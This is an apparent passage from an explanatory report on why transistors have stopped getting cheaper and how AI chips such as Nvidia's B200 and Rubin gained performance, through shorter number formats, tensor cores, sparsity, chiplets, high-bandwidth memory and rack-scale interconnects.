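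Some analysts say the fall stopped at about that time. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip-technology company, argued in 2014 that 28 nanometres was the last node to make transistors cheaper. Milind Shah of Google later reported that the cost per transistor had been flat since 28 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported that Greg Yeric of ARM Research had objected to the early versions of this claim because all the graphs of rising costs came from a single consultancy's model.

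Flamm suggests that the graphs also measured different things. GlobalFoundries, a rival of TSMC, showed that its manufacturing costs were still falling in 2015, while the graphs of rising costs probably included what customers pay for design and masks. A set of masks for a 14-nanometre chip cost an estimated $10 million to $18 million. That adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer over a run of 5,000 wafers, but less than $200 per wafer over a run of 100,000. A new node could therefore make transistors more expensive for a small customer even though it made them cheaper for Intel, which had the longest production runs in the industry.

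The reported wafer prices suggest that transistors kept getting cheaper after 28 nanometres. The price of a wafer rose 3.3-fold from 28 nanometres to N7, but TSMC claims a threefold density gain from N16 to N7 alone, so transistors became cheaper overall if the step from 28 nanometres to N16 raised density by at least 11%. The decline in cost then slowed a lot. Patel and Ahmad calculated that N3E's best layout reduced the cost per transistor by about 15% compared with N5, the weakest improvement from any major process in more than 50 years, and they found no improvement for a typical chip.

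Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost per transistor starts rising after N3E. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, though he is more confident in the direction than in the exact amounts. Reported wafer prices and density gains imply that the cost at A16 is 1.6 to 1.9 times the cost at N5, which is close to his doubling, although he may have relied on some of the same reports. Inflation explains only part of the increase, because at 4% a year it would raise prices by about a third between N5's launch in 2020 and A16's in 2027.

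Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also considers the law dead in terms of cost, because the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson recalls that in the 1990s Moore expected the law to fail if that cost rose by more than 30%. A 30% increase still made each transistor 35% cheaper when density doubled, but at N2's density gain it makes each transistor 13% more expensive.

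Much of the disagreement over when transistors stopped getting cheaper comes from treating different events as the end. The steady fall in price per transistor, of 20 to 30% a year, ended after 28 nanometres. Most of the remaining improvement was gone by N3E, and the price probably began to rise with N2, or with N3 if TechNode's prices are right.

### Why wafers cost more

Newer processes have more steps. TSMC's original N3 used EUV lithography for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as N5, according to Patel and Ahmad. N3E reduced the number to 19 by giving up some density. Manufacturers also have to replace more of their equipment. Bajarin estimates that they could reuse 60 to 70% of it at the last major transition but can reuse much less now, because gate-all-around transistors and backside power need different machines.

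Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Rising factory costs did little harm while the number of transistors a factory could make grew faster. Recently, factory costs have grown more slowly than the law predicts, but still faster than transistor density. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion for N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16. That is an increase of 75 to 88%, while the density of a typical chip rose by about 50% from N5 to N2.

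A factory of that size running at full capacity for five years makes three million wafers, so construction and equipment cost about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2. That difference is about a third of the increase in the wafer price. The rest of the increase comes from materials, energy, maintenance and TSMC's profit.

TSMC can charge more partly because its customers have few alternatives. TrendForce reported that TSMC would also raise prices for its 3- to 7-nanometre processes in 2026, by less than 10%. Established processes like these usually become cheaper to run as the equipment is paid off. TSMC's suppliers have pricing power too. In July 2026, ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, was reportedly planning to raise its lithography equipment prices, setting up a dispute with TSMC (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare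 clash*).

### The dispute over High-NA EUV

The optics in High-NA EUV machines gather light from a wider angle, which lets the machines print lines as fine as 8 nanometres in one exposure. They cost about $400 million each, roughly twice as much as standard EUV machines, and TSMC plans to do without them through 2029, according to *TSMC shows smaller faster chips without a pricey new tool from ASML*, a Reuters story in The Standard. In April 2026, Kevin Zhang of TSMC called them "very, very expensive", according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore.

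In *The New Intel Trinity. Hi-NA too expensive?*, Hutcheson (2026) doubts that price was the real reason. Standard EUV needs two exposures to print the finest layers, so keeping the same output takes two machines, which together cost as much as one High-NA machine. Makers of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers, are adopting High-NA despite being very sensitive to cost. He thinks the obstacle was that High-NA optics print only half the usual area at once, about 430 square millimetres. To make a die as large as the B200's, a manufacturer would have to join two exposures precisely, which lowers the yield.

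Later events partly support him. In September 2026, ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would use High-NA in volume production from 2030. The two companies also began work on larger masks that would remove the need to join exposures, and they aim to have them ready for production by 2033. The size limit matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since TSMC intends to start three years before the larger masks are due. The two reasons also overlap, because a lower yield raises costs.

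### The cost of designing a chip

Design costs, which are separate from the wafer price, also affect who can use a new node. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nanometres in 2004 and $270 million at the 14- and 16-nanometre nodes in 2014. HWCooling puts the cost for a 2-nanometre chip at up to $725 million. That would be $145 per chip if spread over five million chips, but $7,250 per chip over 100,000. Five million is roughly the number of Blackwell accelerators (the B200's generation) that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Makers of low-volume chips therefore often stay on older processes, where each transistor may cost more to manufacture but design and masks cost far less.

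### Why AI companies still buy the newest chips

Processor silicon accounts for only 2 to 3% of the selling price of B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost as follows:

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
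| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 |

Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. The silicon costs about $1,100, including processor dies lost in failed packages, which is less than 4% of the price. The share is small partly because Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on the chip. The dies account for 14% of the production cost. This is typical of the industry, since Epoch AI found that processor dies made up 13 to 14% of component spending for Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

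If Nvidia made dies of the same size on $30,000 wafers with the same yield, the pair would cost about $1,600 instead of $900. The extra $700 is about 2% of the selling price. In return, N2 circuits would need about half as much power as N5 circuits for the same work, based on TSMC's figures. A B200 draws about one kilowatt, so its electricity costs around $3,500 over five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if only half of that power goes to the processor's logic, N2 would save about $875, more than the extra cost of the silicon.

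The saving is worth more to a data centre that can't get more electricity, because its owner can use the freed power to run additional chips. Bajarin says AI companies now judge hardware by output per watt and by the revenue a cluster of chips can earn, rather than by cost per transistor. They can therefore accept more expensive transistors, but makers of cheap devices often cannot. He argues rising costs would have limited further shrinking much more without demand from AI.

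## How much of the gain in AI chips came from smaller transistors?

Smaller transistors account for about an eighth of the gain in AI chips' peak speed since 2012, according to the best-known estimate, by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. He counts only the energy that new manufacturing processes saved. Including the extra transistors they made room for raises the share to about a third. Most of the gain came from calculating with shorter numbers and from instructions that each do more work, and neither can add much more.

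### Dally's breakdown

Dally (2023) calculated in *Hardware for Deep Learning* that the speed of a single Nvidia chip at inference (running a trained model) had increased 1,000-fold in ten years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) put the gain at 5,000-fold in twelve years. Both figures compare peak ratings, and the type of arithmetic changed over those years.

| Chip | Year | Process | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Arithmetic |
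|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 16-bit, first tensor cores |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 8-bit |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 8-bit, with sparsity |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 20,000 | 4-bit, with sparsity, two dies |

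Dally split the gain into these factors:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | None | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so each factor's share is measured in doublings. A 4,800-fold gain is 12.2 doublings, and the process accounts for 1.6 of them, or 13%. The process also accounts for 13% of the gain to H100.

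Dally (2026) said in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that he measures the process factor by performance per watt. From 28 to 4 nanometres, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, although one might expect a sevenfold improvement from the node names.

The chips also draw more power. Dally's 2024 slides list a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, so power per chip rose about fourfold. The B200's second die accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from higher power per die, which the breakdown doesn't list separately.

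### Why shorter numbers save so much

A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, by combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adding up the results. Two 32-bit integers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, two 16-bit integers need 256, and two 8-bit integers need 64. Halving the bits therefore removes about three-quarters of the multiplier. An adder handles each bit once, so halving the bits only halves its size.

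Multiplying floating-point numbers works in a similar way. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits, and the chip multiplies only the mantissas. A standard 32-bit number has a 24-bit mantissa, counting an implied leading 1, and a 16-bit number has an 11-bit one. The number of bit combinations therefore falls from 576 (24 × 24) to 121 (11 × 11), a factor of 4.8. In Dally's figures for circuits on an old 45-nanometre process, the multiplier's area falls by almost the same factor, 4.7.

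| Operation (45 nm) | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small SRAM | 5 | |
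| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | |

Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in 32-bit floating point. With 8-bit integers and a 32-bit total, it takes 0.3 picojoules, about 15 times less, which is close to the factor of 16 in Dally's breakdown.

The step from 8 to 4 bits added only a factor of 2, probably because only the multiplication takes less energy. By the same figures, a 4-bit multiplication should take about 0.05 picojoules, a quarter as much as an 8-bit one, but adding the product to the total still takes 0.1, so the whole operation needs half the energy.

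Halving the number of bits speeds up a chip by less than the savings in the multiplier alone would suggest. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists the A100's peak without sparsity as 156 trillion operations per second in a shortened 32-bit format, 312 trillion in 16 bits and 624 trillion in 8 bits, so the rate doubles at each step. One reason is that the wires and memories feeding the multipliers still carry half as many bits per number, not a quarter. At a doubling per step, going from 32 to 4 bits gives a factor of 8, whereas Dally attributes a factor of 32 to the change in format. By this measure, the remaining factor of four would have to come from elsewhere, such as more multipliers.

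### How tensor cores spread the cost of an instruction

A processor uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU at 45 nanometres. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia reduced the overhead per operation by introducing instructions that perform many operations at once.

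| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy (pJ) | Energy per operation with overhead (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 1.1 |

Tensor cores are the circuits that carry out the matrix instruction. The first ones multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The energy per operation is lower than with separate multiply-adds by a factor of about 14, close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown.

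Dally's slides show the overhead falling from 2,000% for a multiply-add to 22% for the 16-bit matrix instruction and 16% for an 8-bit one. The 2,000% is relative to the arithmetic energy, but the two lower figures seem to be shares of the total energy. Relative to the arithmetic energy, they would be 27% and 19%.

The V100 shows the effect of tensor cores on their own. Its ordinary circuits could perform 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about 30 trillion 16-bit operations, while its tensor cores reached 125 trillion. That is about four times the 16-bit rate, well short of a 12.5-fold gain. Saving energy on instructions does not by itself add multipliers, which take up space on the chip. Later chips had room for larger tensor cores.

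### What sparsity requires

Many of a neural network's weights are close to zero and have little effect on its output. Researchers had long known they could remove most of these weights without losing accuracy, but the remaining ones were scattered irregularly, and finding them took extra work. Dally and his colleagues built several experimental chips to exploit this sparsity. In his 2022 slides, Dally called real energy savings "surprisingly difficult" and described the gains from two of those chips as marginal.

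Nvidia's solution, introduced with the A100, forces the zeros into a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity. In every group of four weights, at most two may be non-zero. The developer trains the network normally, then sets the smallest weights in each group to zero and trains it again so that the others compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and a short code for their positions. It uses the code to pick out the matching inputs and skips the other multiplications, which doubles the peak rate.

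A developer who doesn't prune and retrain a model this way gains nothing from sparsity. Without sparsity, the B200's peak is about 10,000 trillion operations per second, and the twelve-year gain is about 2,500-fold.

### What the extra transistors did

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic provides a check on the process factor, because it uses neither shorter numbers nor tensor cores. Dally's 2022 slides list 3.95 trillion operations per second for the K20X's generation and 10.6 trillion for the P100's, both at 300 watts, which is a 2.7-fold gain from 28 to 16 nanometres. Nvidia specifies 235 watts for the K20X, which lowers the gain in performance per watt to 2.1-fold. Part of this gain may come from better circuit design.

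If the total process factor is 3, the move from 16 to 4 nanometres contributed only a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, which seems too little for several generations of manufacturing. In the 2022 slides, Dally himself expected a factor of 2 to 2.5 from processes beyond 16 nanometres. Multiplying that by the earlier gain gives a total process factor of roughly 4 to 7, which would make the process share of the overall gain 16 to 23% instead of 13%.

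Counting transistors raises the share further. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about 11 times as many. The H100's die is about 45% larger, so density rose nearly eightfold. This is compatible with Dally's smaller factor. If wires are almost three times closer together in both directions, almost nine times as many circuits fit in the same area. But with the voltage almost fixed, the energy of each switching event falls only roughly in proportion to length, to perhaps a third.

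The tensor cores needed those transistors. The H100 can perform about 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second without sparsity. At about 1.8 gigahertz, that takes roughly 280,000 multiply-add circuits working at once. Built on a 45-nanometre process, those circuits would, by Dally's figures, draw 750 watts and cover more than 800 square millimetres, about the largest die a standard scanner can print. Even on the 28-nanometre process used for the K20X, they would fill more than half of that chip's die, not counting memory or wiring.

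On a logarithmic scale, an elevenfold increase in transistors is 35% of a 1,000-fold gain, and an eightfold increase in density is 30%. These percentages can't simply replace the 13% in Dally's table, because his other factors already include some of the same gain. The matrix instruction saved energy only because the chip had room for the multipliers, and the extra multipliers were practical only because the numbers were short. Because these causes depend on each other, any split between them is partly a matter of choice. Dally's breakdown is a good guide to where the energy savings came from, but it doesn't imply that Nvidia could have achieved 87% of the improvement on a 28-nanometre process.

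### Huang's law and the longer trend

The rapid growth of GPU performance is called Huang's law, after Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it. In the version Huang presented in 2024, performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

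Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise this version in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* because it uses only five chips or chip generations and switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. It implies growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, and they consider it unsuitable for forecasting because numbers cannot keep getting shorter. With the format fixed at 16 bits and no sparsity, peak speed rose 118-fold, from 19 trillion to 2,250 trillion operations per second, which is a doubling every 1.2 years.

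Their own study covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. For each measure they fitted a constant annual growth rate, first to all the GPUs and then to the fastest GPU of each year. They used tensor-core speeds where available. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits until 2016, so the study used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips.

| Measure | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, fastest GPU each year |
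|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

The speeds in the table exclude sparsity. Including it would shorten the 16-bit doubling time for all GPUs to 1.27 years. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, so a chip can now do far more calculations in the time it takes to fetch a number from memory. Prices have also risen, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, compared with 62% for speed alone. The price figures are the least reliable, because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices and Del Sozzo and colleagues found none for a third of the GPUs. The speeds also assume clock rates that a chip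 can hold only briefly.

The study also shows how designers reallocate transistors. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI does not. Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's fastest GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at dense 16-bit arithmetic, but its peak 4-bit speed is about 40% higher. A chipmaker can improve AI performance this way without better transistors, but only until there are no other functions left to cut.

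### Why Epoch AI found slower growth

Epoch AI reported growth of 36% a year for 16-bit speed and 28% for 32-bit speed, little more than half the rates found by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI includes accelerators from many manufacturers, so rarely used chips influence its trend as much as common ones. It also treats tensor cores and ordinary circuits as separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because the two share the limited space on a chip.

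Combining them is reasonable for measuring past progress, since buyers did benefit from tensor cores, but it counts a one-time jump as part of the annual growth rate. A comparison with AMD shows how large the jump was. AMD's fastest GPU of 2017 had no matrix circuits, and Nvidia's V100, which did, was 5.1 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added them in 2020, and by 2025 its fastest GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

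Measuring from the V100 excludes the jump. Dense 16-bit speed rose from 125 trillion operations per second on the V100 in 2017 to 2,250 trillion on the B200 in 2024, or 51% a year. The B200 has two dies, and growth per die was 37% a year, which is a better guide to what chip designers can still achieve within a single die than either 62% or 138%.

The United States' export rules use a measure that removes the effect of the number format. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't change the result. On this measure, without sparsity, the gain from the K20X to the B200 is about 290 times instead of 5,000. MUFG's *Huangs Law Replaces Moores Law Using Software on a Chip* (2026) puts Blackwell at more than 200 billion transistors, 28 times as many as the K20X. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from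 using each transistor more effectively, including by running it at higher clock speeds.

### Which gains can recur

Better processes should continue to help at about the same rate as before. Their past contribution, a factor of 3 in twelve years, works out to 9.6% a year, close to the 10 to 13% annual gain in energy efficiency that TSMC's plans imply up to 2028. If the other sources of improvement slow down, smaller transistors will account for a larger share of future gains, even if they improve no faster than before.

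Complex instructions can bring almost no further gains. In his 2026 lecture, Dally put the instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by only about an eighth. Sparsity could improve efficiency further if networks worked with only one in four weights non-zero, or if chips also skipped zeros in the data passing through the network, but the earlier failures suggest that this will be hard. Nvidia can add more dies to a package, though each one adds to the cost and power consumption.

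Reducing the energy used by arithmetic would also bring smaller benefits than before. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and storing and moving data used the rest. Even if arithmetic took no energy, the accelerator would be less than twice as efficient.

Dally told his audience in Singapore that the easy gains were gone but that there was room for several more doublings. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could make hardware ten times as efficient. One idea is to store the logarithms of numbers, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers, and an adder needs much less chip area and energy than a multiplier. With 4 bits, the largest rounding error would be 9%, compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. But adding two numbers stored this way requires converting them back first. Dally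 proposes sorting the products into a few groups, summing each group and converting only the totals.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at past rates, because shorter numbers and multi-die chips may soon bring diminishing returns. Dally's view is closer to theirs than it seems, because even if all of his tenfold gain went into speed, it would sustain a doubling every 1.43 years for less than five years.

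### How 4-bit numbers work

A 4-bit floating-point number, or FP4, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Chips make this coarse format useful by storing a scale factor for each small group of values and multiplying the whole group by it.

*Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) describes the two 4-bit block floating point formats that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4 stores one for every 32 values, for a total of 4.25 bits per value, but its scale factors can only be powers of two.

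The scale can also ignore rare extreme values. If most of a network's weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2 but a few reach 0.8, a scale that covers all of them wastes most of its steps on rare values. Cutting off the extremes distorts a few weights but leaves more steps to represent the others precisely. Dally says that choosing the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Scale factors also take up space on the chip. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) argues that NVFP4's small groups and floating-point scales add substantial area and power to the matrix circuits, and proposes a format called HiFloat4 instead. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests HiFloat4 for Huawei's accelerators and cites an estimate that the format needs about 10% less power than NVFP4, but includes no power measurements of its own.

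The overhead from scale factors matters more as numbers get shorter. With one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, going from 4 bits to 2 would cut storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per value, saving 44% instead of 50%. Going from 2 bits to 1 would save 40%.

### Training in 4 bits

Training is harder to do in low precision than inference because it adjusts the weights in many small steps, and rounding errors that tend to go in the same direction can accumulate over a long run. Developers can now train even large models with most, but not all, of the arithmetic in 4 bits.

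*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights that Nvidia trained in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Its prediction error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, though a small gap appeared late in training, and the two scored similarly on most tests. In June 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights. Nvidia (2026) reports using NVFP4 for the model's initial training, on 20 trillion tokens. Most of the model's matrix layers used 4-bit numbers throughout, but some kept higher precision.

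Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested how necessary those exceptions are. They combined the best techniques from earlier work to train models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights on up to 1 trillion tokens. With the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits, the models had final prediction errors less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of fully 16-bit versions, respectively. With every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training became unstable after about 300 billion tokens and failed.

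They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments with small models are therefore poor evidence that a format will work at full scale.

Larger training runs may even favour higher precision. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula for how a model's error depends on its size, data and number format. Larger models and more data reduce some sources of error, but part of the error from low precision remains, so it makes up a larger share of the total as the compute budget grows. In an earlier formula by Kumar and colleagues, the best precision was the same for every budget. If the newer formula is right, the largest developers will gain the least from training below 4 bits.

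### Below 4 bits

For inference, developers can convert a finished model to 4 bits with little loss of quality. *SharQ* (2026) cites a method that made whole models run up to 2.2 times faster on a B200. The chip's 4-bit peak is about four times its 16-bit peak, so the practical gain is roughly half the rated gain. *TernaryLM* (2026) notes that converting a finished model to fewer than 4 bits usually makes its quality collapse.

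Training a model for low precision from the start works better than lowering its precision afterward. Much of the research on this approach uses ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 and carry about 1.58 bits of information each. Multiplying a number by such a weight means keeping it, dropping it or changing its sign, so the chip needs no multiplier for this step.

Researchers disagree about how much ternary weights reduce a model's quality. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) says that models trained with ternary weights can match full-precision ones. However, *Ternary Mamba* (2026) reports that its ternary model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 48.1% on seven tests, while the 16-bit original averaged 55.5%. BitNet, a ternary model of the same size but with a different architecture, scored 45.4%. The ternary version of Mamba had only four GPU-hours of extra training, so a longer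 run might narrow the gap with the original.

The models in these studies are small. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarises two of the larger studies: Spectra trained ternary models with up to 3.9 billion weights, and ParetoQ compared 1- to 4-bit weights in models with up to 8 billion. ParetoQ got better results by spending about 90% of the training budget in full precision and switching to fewer bits only at the end. Models with weights of 2 bits or fewer also needed more training data. This approach gives developers a smaller model to run but saves little on training.

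Most methods for converting finished models store only the weights in fewer bits. According to *TWLA* (2026), they keep the data passing through the network in full precision and expand the weights again before multiplying. This saves memory and the time needed to fetch the weights, but the arithmetic takes no less work. *TWLA* combines ternary weights with 4-bit data, needs no retraining, and outperforms earlier methods at 2 bits or fewer.

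Choosing better values for the weights may also help. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) trained models whose weights take values from a short table fitted to them, instead of evenly spaced steps. This lowered prediction error at every precision tested, most of all at the lowest. But Blackwell's tensor cores have no format shorter than 4 bits, so for now going below 4 bits mainly saves memory. To increase peak speed again, as the move to FP4 did, chipmakers would need new circuits, and developers would need to show that large models work with both weights and data below 4 bits.

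## How do chipmakers add computing power without shrinking transistors?

Chipmakers put several chips, called dies, and their memory into one package, then wire many packages together to work as one machine. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has two large dies and 336 billion transistors, and a standard rack links 72 Rubins. In 4-bit arithmetic, one Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 of 2024. The main drawback is that a second die draws about as much power as the first, whereas under Dennard scaling a chip could gain transistors without using more power.

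### The reticle limit

A lithography scanner can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, before it moves to the next part of the wafer. This reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for the mask) sets the maximum size of a chip that a manufacturer can print in one step, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). The biggest AI dies measure about 800 square millimetres.

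Larger chips would be wasteful even if scanners could print them. The share of dies without a defect is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies are free of defects, only 20% of dies twice that size would be at the same defect rate. A manufacturer that tests the smaller dies and pairs the good ones can sell 45% of its silicon instead of 20%.

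Designers also add spare circuits so that a single defect doesn't ruin a die. AMD switches on 32 of the 34 processing blocks in each compute die of its MI455X accelerator, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

### Dies side by side

When a processor is split into several dies, or chiplets, signals have to cross between them, and the wires on an ordinary circuit board are too coarse to carry enough data. TSMC's solution is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the dies next to each other on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. According to All About Industries, the benefit is a very large number of short, parallel connections. For its largest packages, TSMC uses CoWoS-L, a version with small silicon bridges only where the wiring needs to be finest.

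Rubin's two dies exchange data over a link that Nvidia calls NV-HBI. Notebookcheck puts the package's size at about four times the reticle limit, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell, the B200's generation. TSMC can now make packages up to 5.5 times the limit.

If assembly fails, the manufacturer can lose good dies and expensive memory. Epoch AI estimated this loss at $1,000 for each B200. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages have yields above 98%, so the process has probably improved since then. At that rate, the average loss on a package with the B200's $3,800 worth of dies and memory would be about $80.

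### Memory next to the processor

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies. The manufacturer thins the dies, stacks them and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. Rubin has eight stacks of 12 dies each. Each stack holds 36 gigabytes, or three per die.

The interposer makes it possible to connect every stack to the processor with thousands of wires. HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data wires per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each:

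12 stacks × 2,048 wires × 7.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 23.3 terabytes per second (TB/s)

This is the MI455X's bandwidth. Rubin has only eight stacks, so each wire must carry 9.4 gigabits per second to reach its 19.2 TB/s. Nvidia originally promised up to 22 TB/s, which would have required 10.7 gigabits per second on each wire. The lower speed probably lets Nvidia accept more of the memory its suppliers make, which matters while HBM is scarce.

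HBM is also expensive, accounting for almost half of the B200's production cost, and the stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor. Arithmetic speed is still growing faster than bandwidth. From AMD's MI355X to its successor, the MI455X, 4-bit speed rose fourfold while bandwidth rose 2.9-fold, so bandwidth per 4-bit operation fell by more than a quarter. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the newer chip has more bandwidth per operation, which is true in 16-bit arithmetic, where speed only doubled.

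### Dies on top of each other

TSMC's SoIC technology stacks processor dies. TSMC polishes two dies until they are extremely flat, then presses them together so that their copper contacts fuse without solder. Stacked dies can have more connections, and shorter ones, than dies placed side by side.

The MI455X uses both arrangements. It has two base dies, made on N3, each with 96 megabytes of cache (SRAM that holds recently used data for quick access). AMD bonds four N2 compute dies on top of each base die. The cache can deliver 54 TB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of the HBM. Keeping the cache on N3 makes economic sense because N2 wafers cost more and make SRAM only slightly denser.

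Heat is the main difficulty with stacking dies. The cooler touches only the top of the stack, so heat from the lower die has to pass through the upper one. AMD's arrangement helps because it puts the compute dies, which produce most of the heat, on top.

Nvidia plans to stack several GPU dies on top of each other in Feynman, its 2028 generation, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Stacking makes cooling harder, because two stacked dies at full power would send twice as much heat through each square millimetre of the cooler's surface as one die. TSMC expects to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacks of two N2 dies.

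### Racks that work as one machine

The largest models don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers spread each model over many accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Bandwidth falls at every step away from the processor. On the MI455X, it drops from 54 TB/s for the cache to 23.3 for the HBM, 3.6 for links to other GPUs in the rack and 0.6 for links to other racks.

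AMD's Helios rack connects 72 GPUs through 12 switch chips. Every GPU has three links to every switch, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. If one switch fails, each GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth, but the work continues. The links inside the rack are copper, which is cheap and needs little power but only works over short distances. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack also has 72 GPUs. Nvidia now lists 3 TB/s for each GPU's links within the rack, down from the 3.6 TB/s it announced earlier.

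Amazon makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its Trainium3 has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B300, but a full Trainium3 system has 144 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* calculates that the two systems are equally fast as a result.

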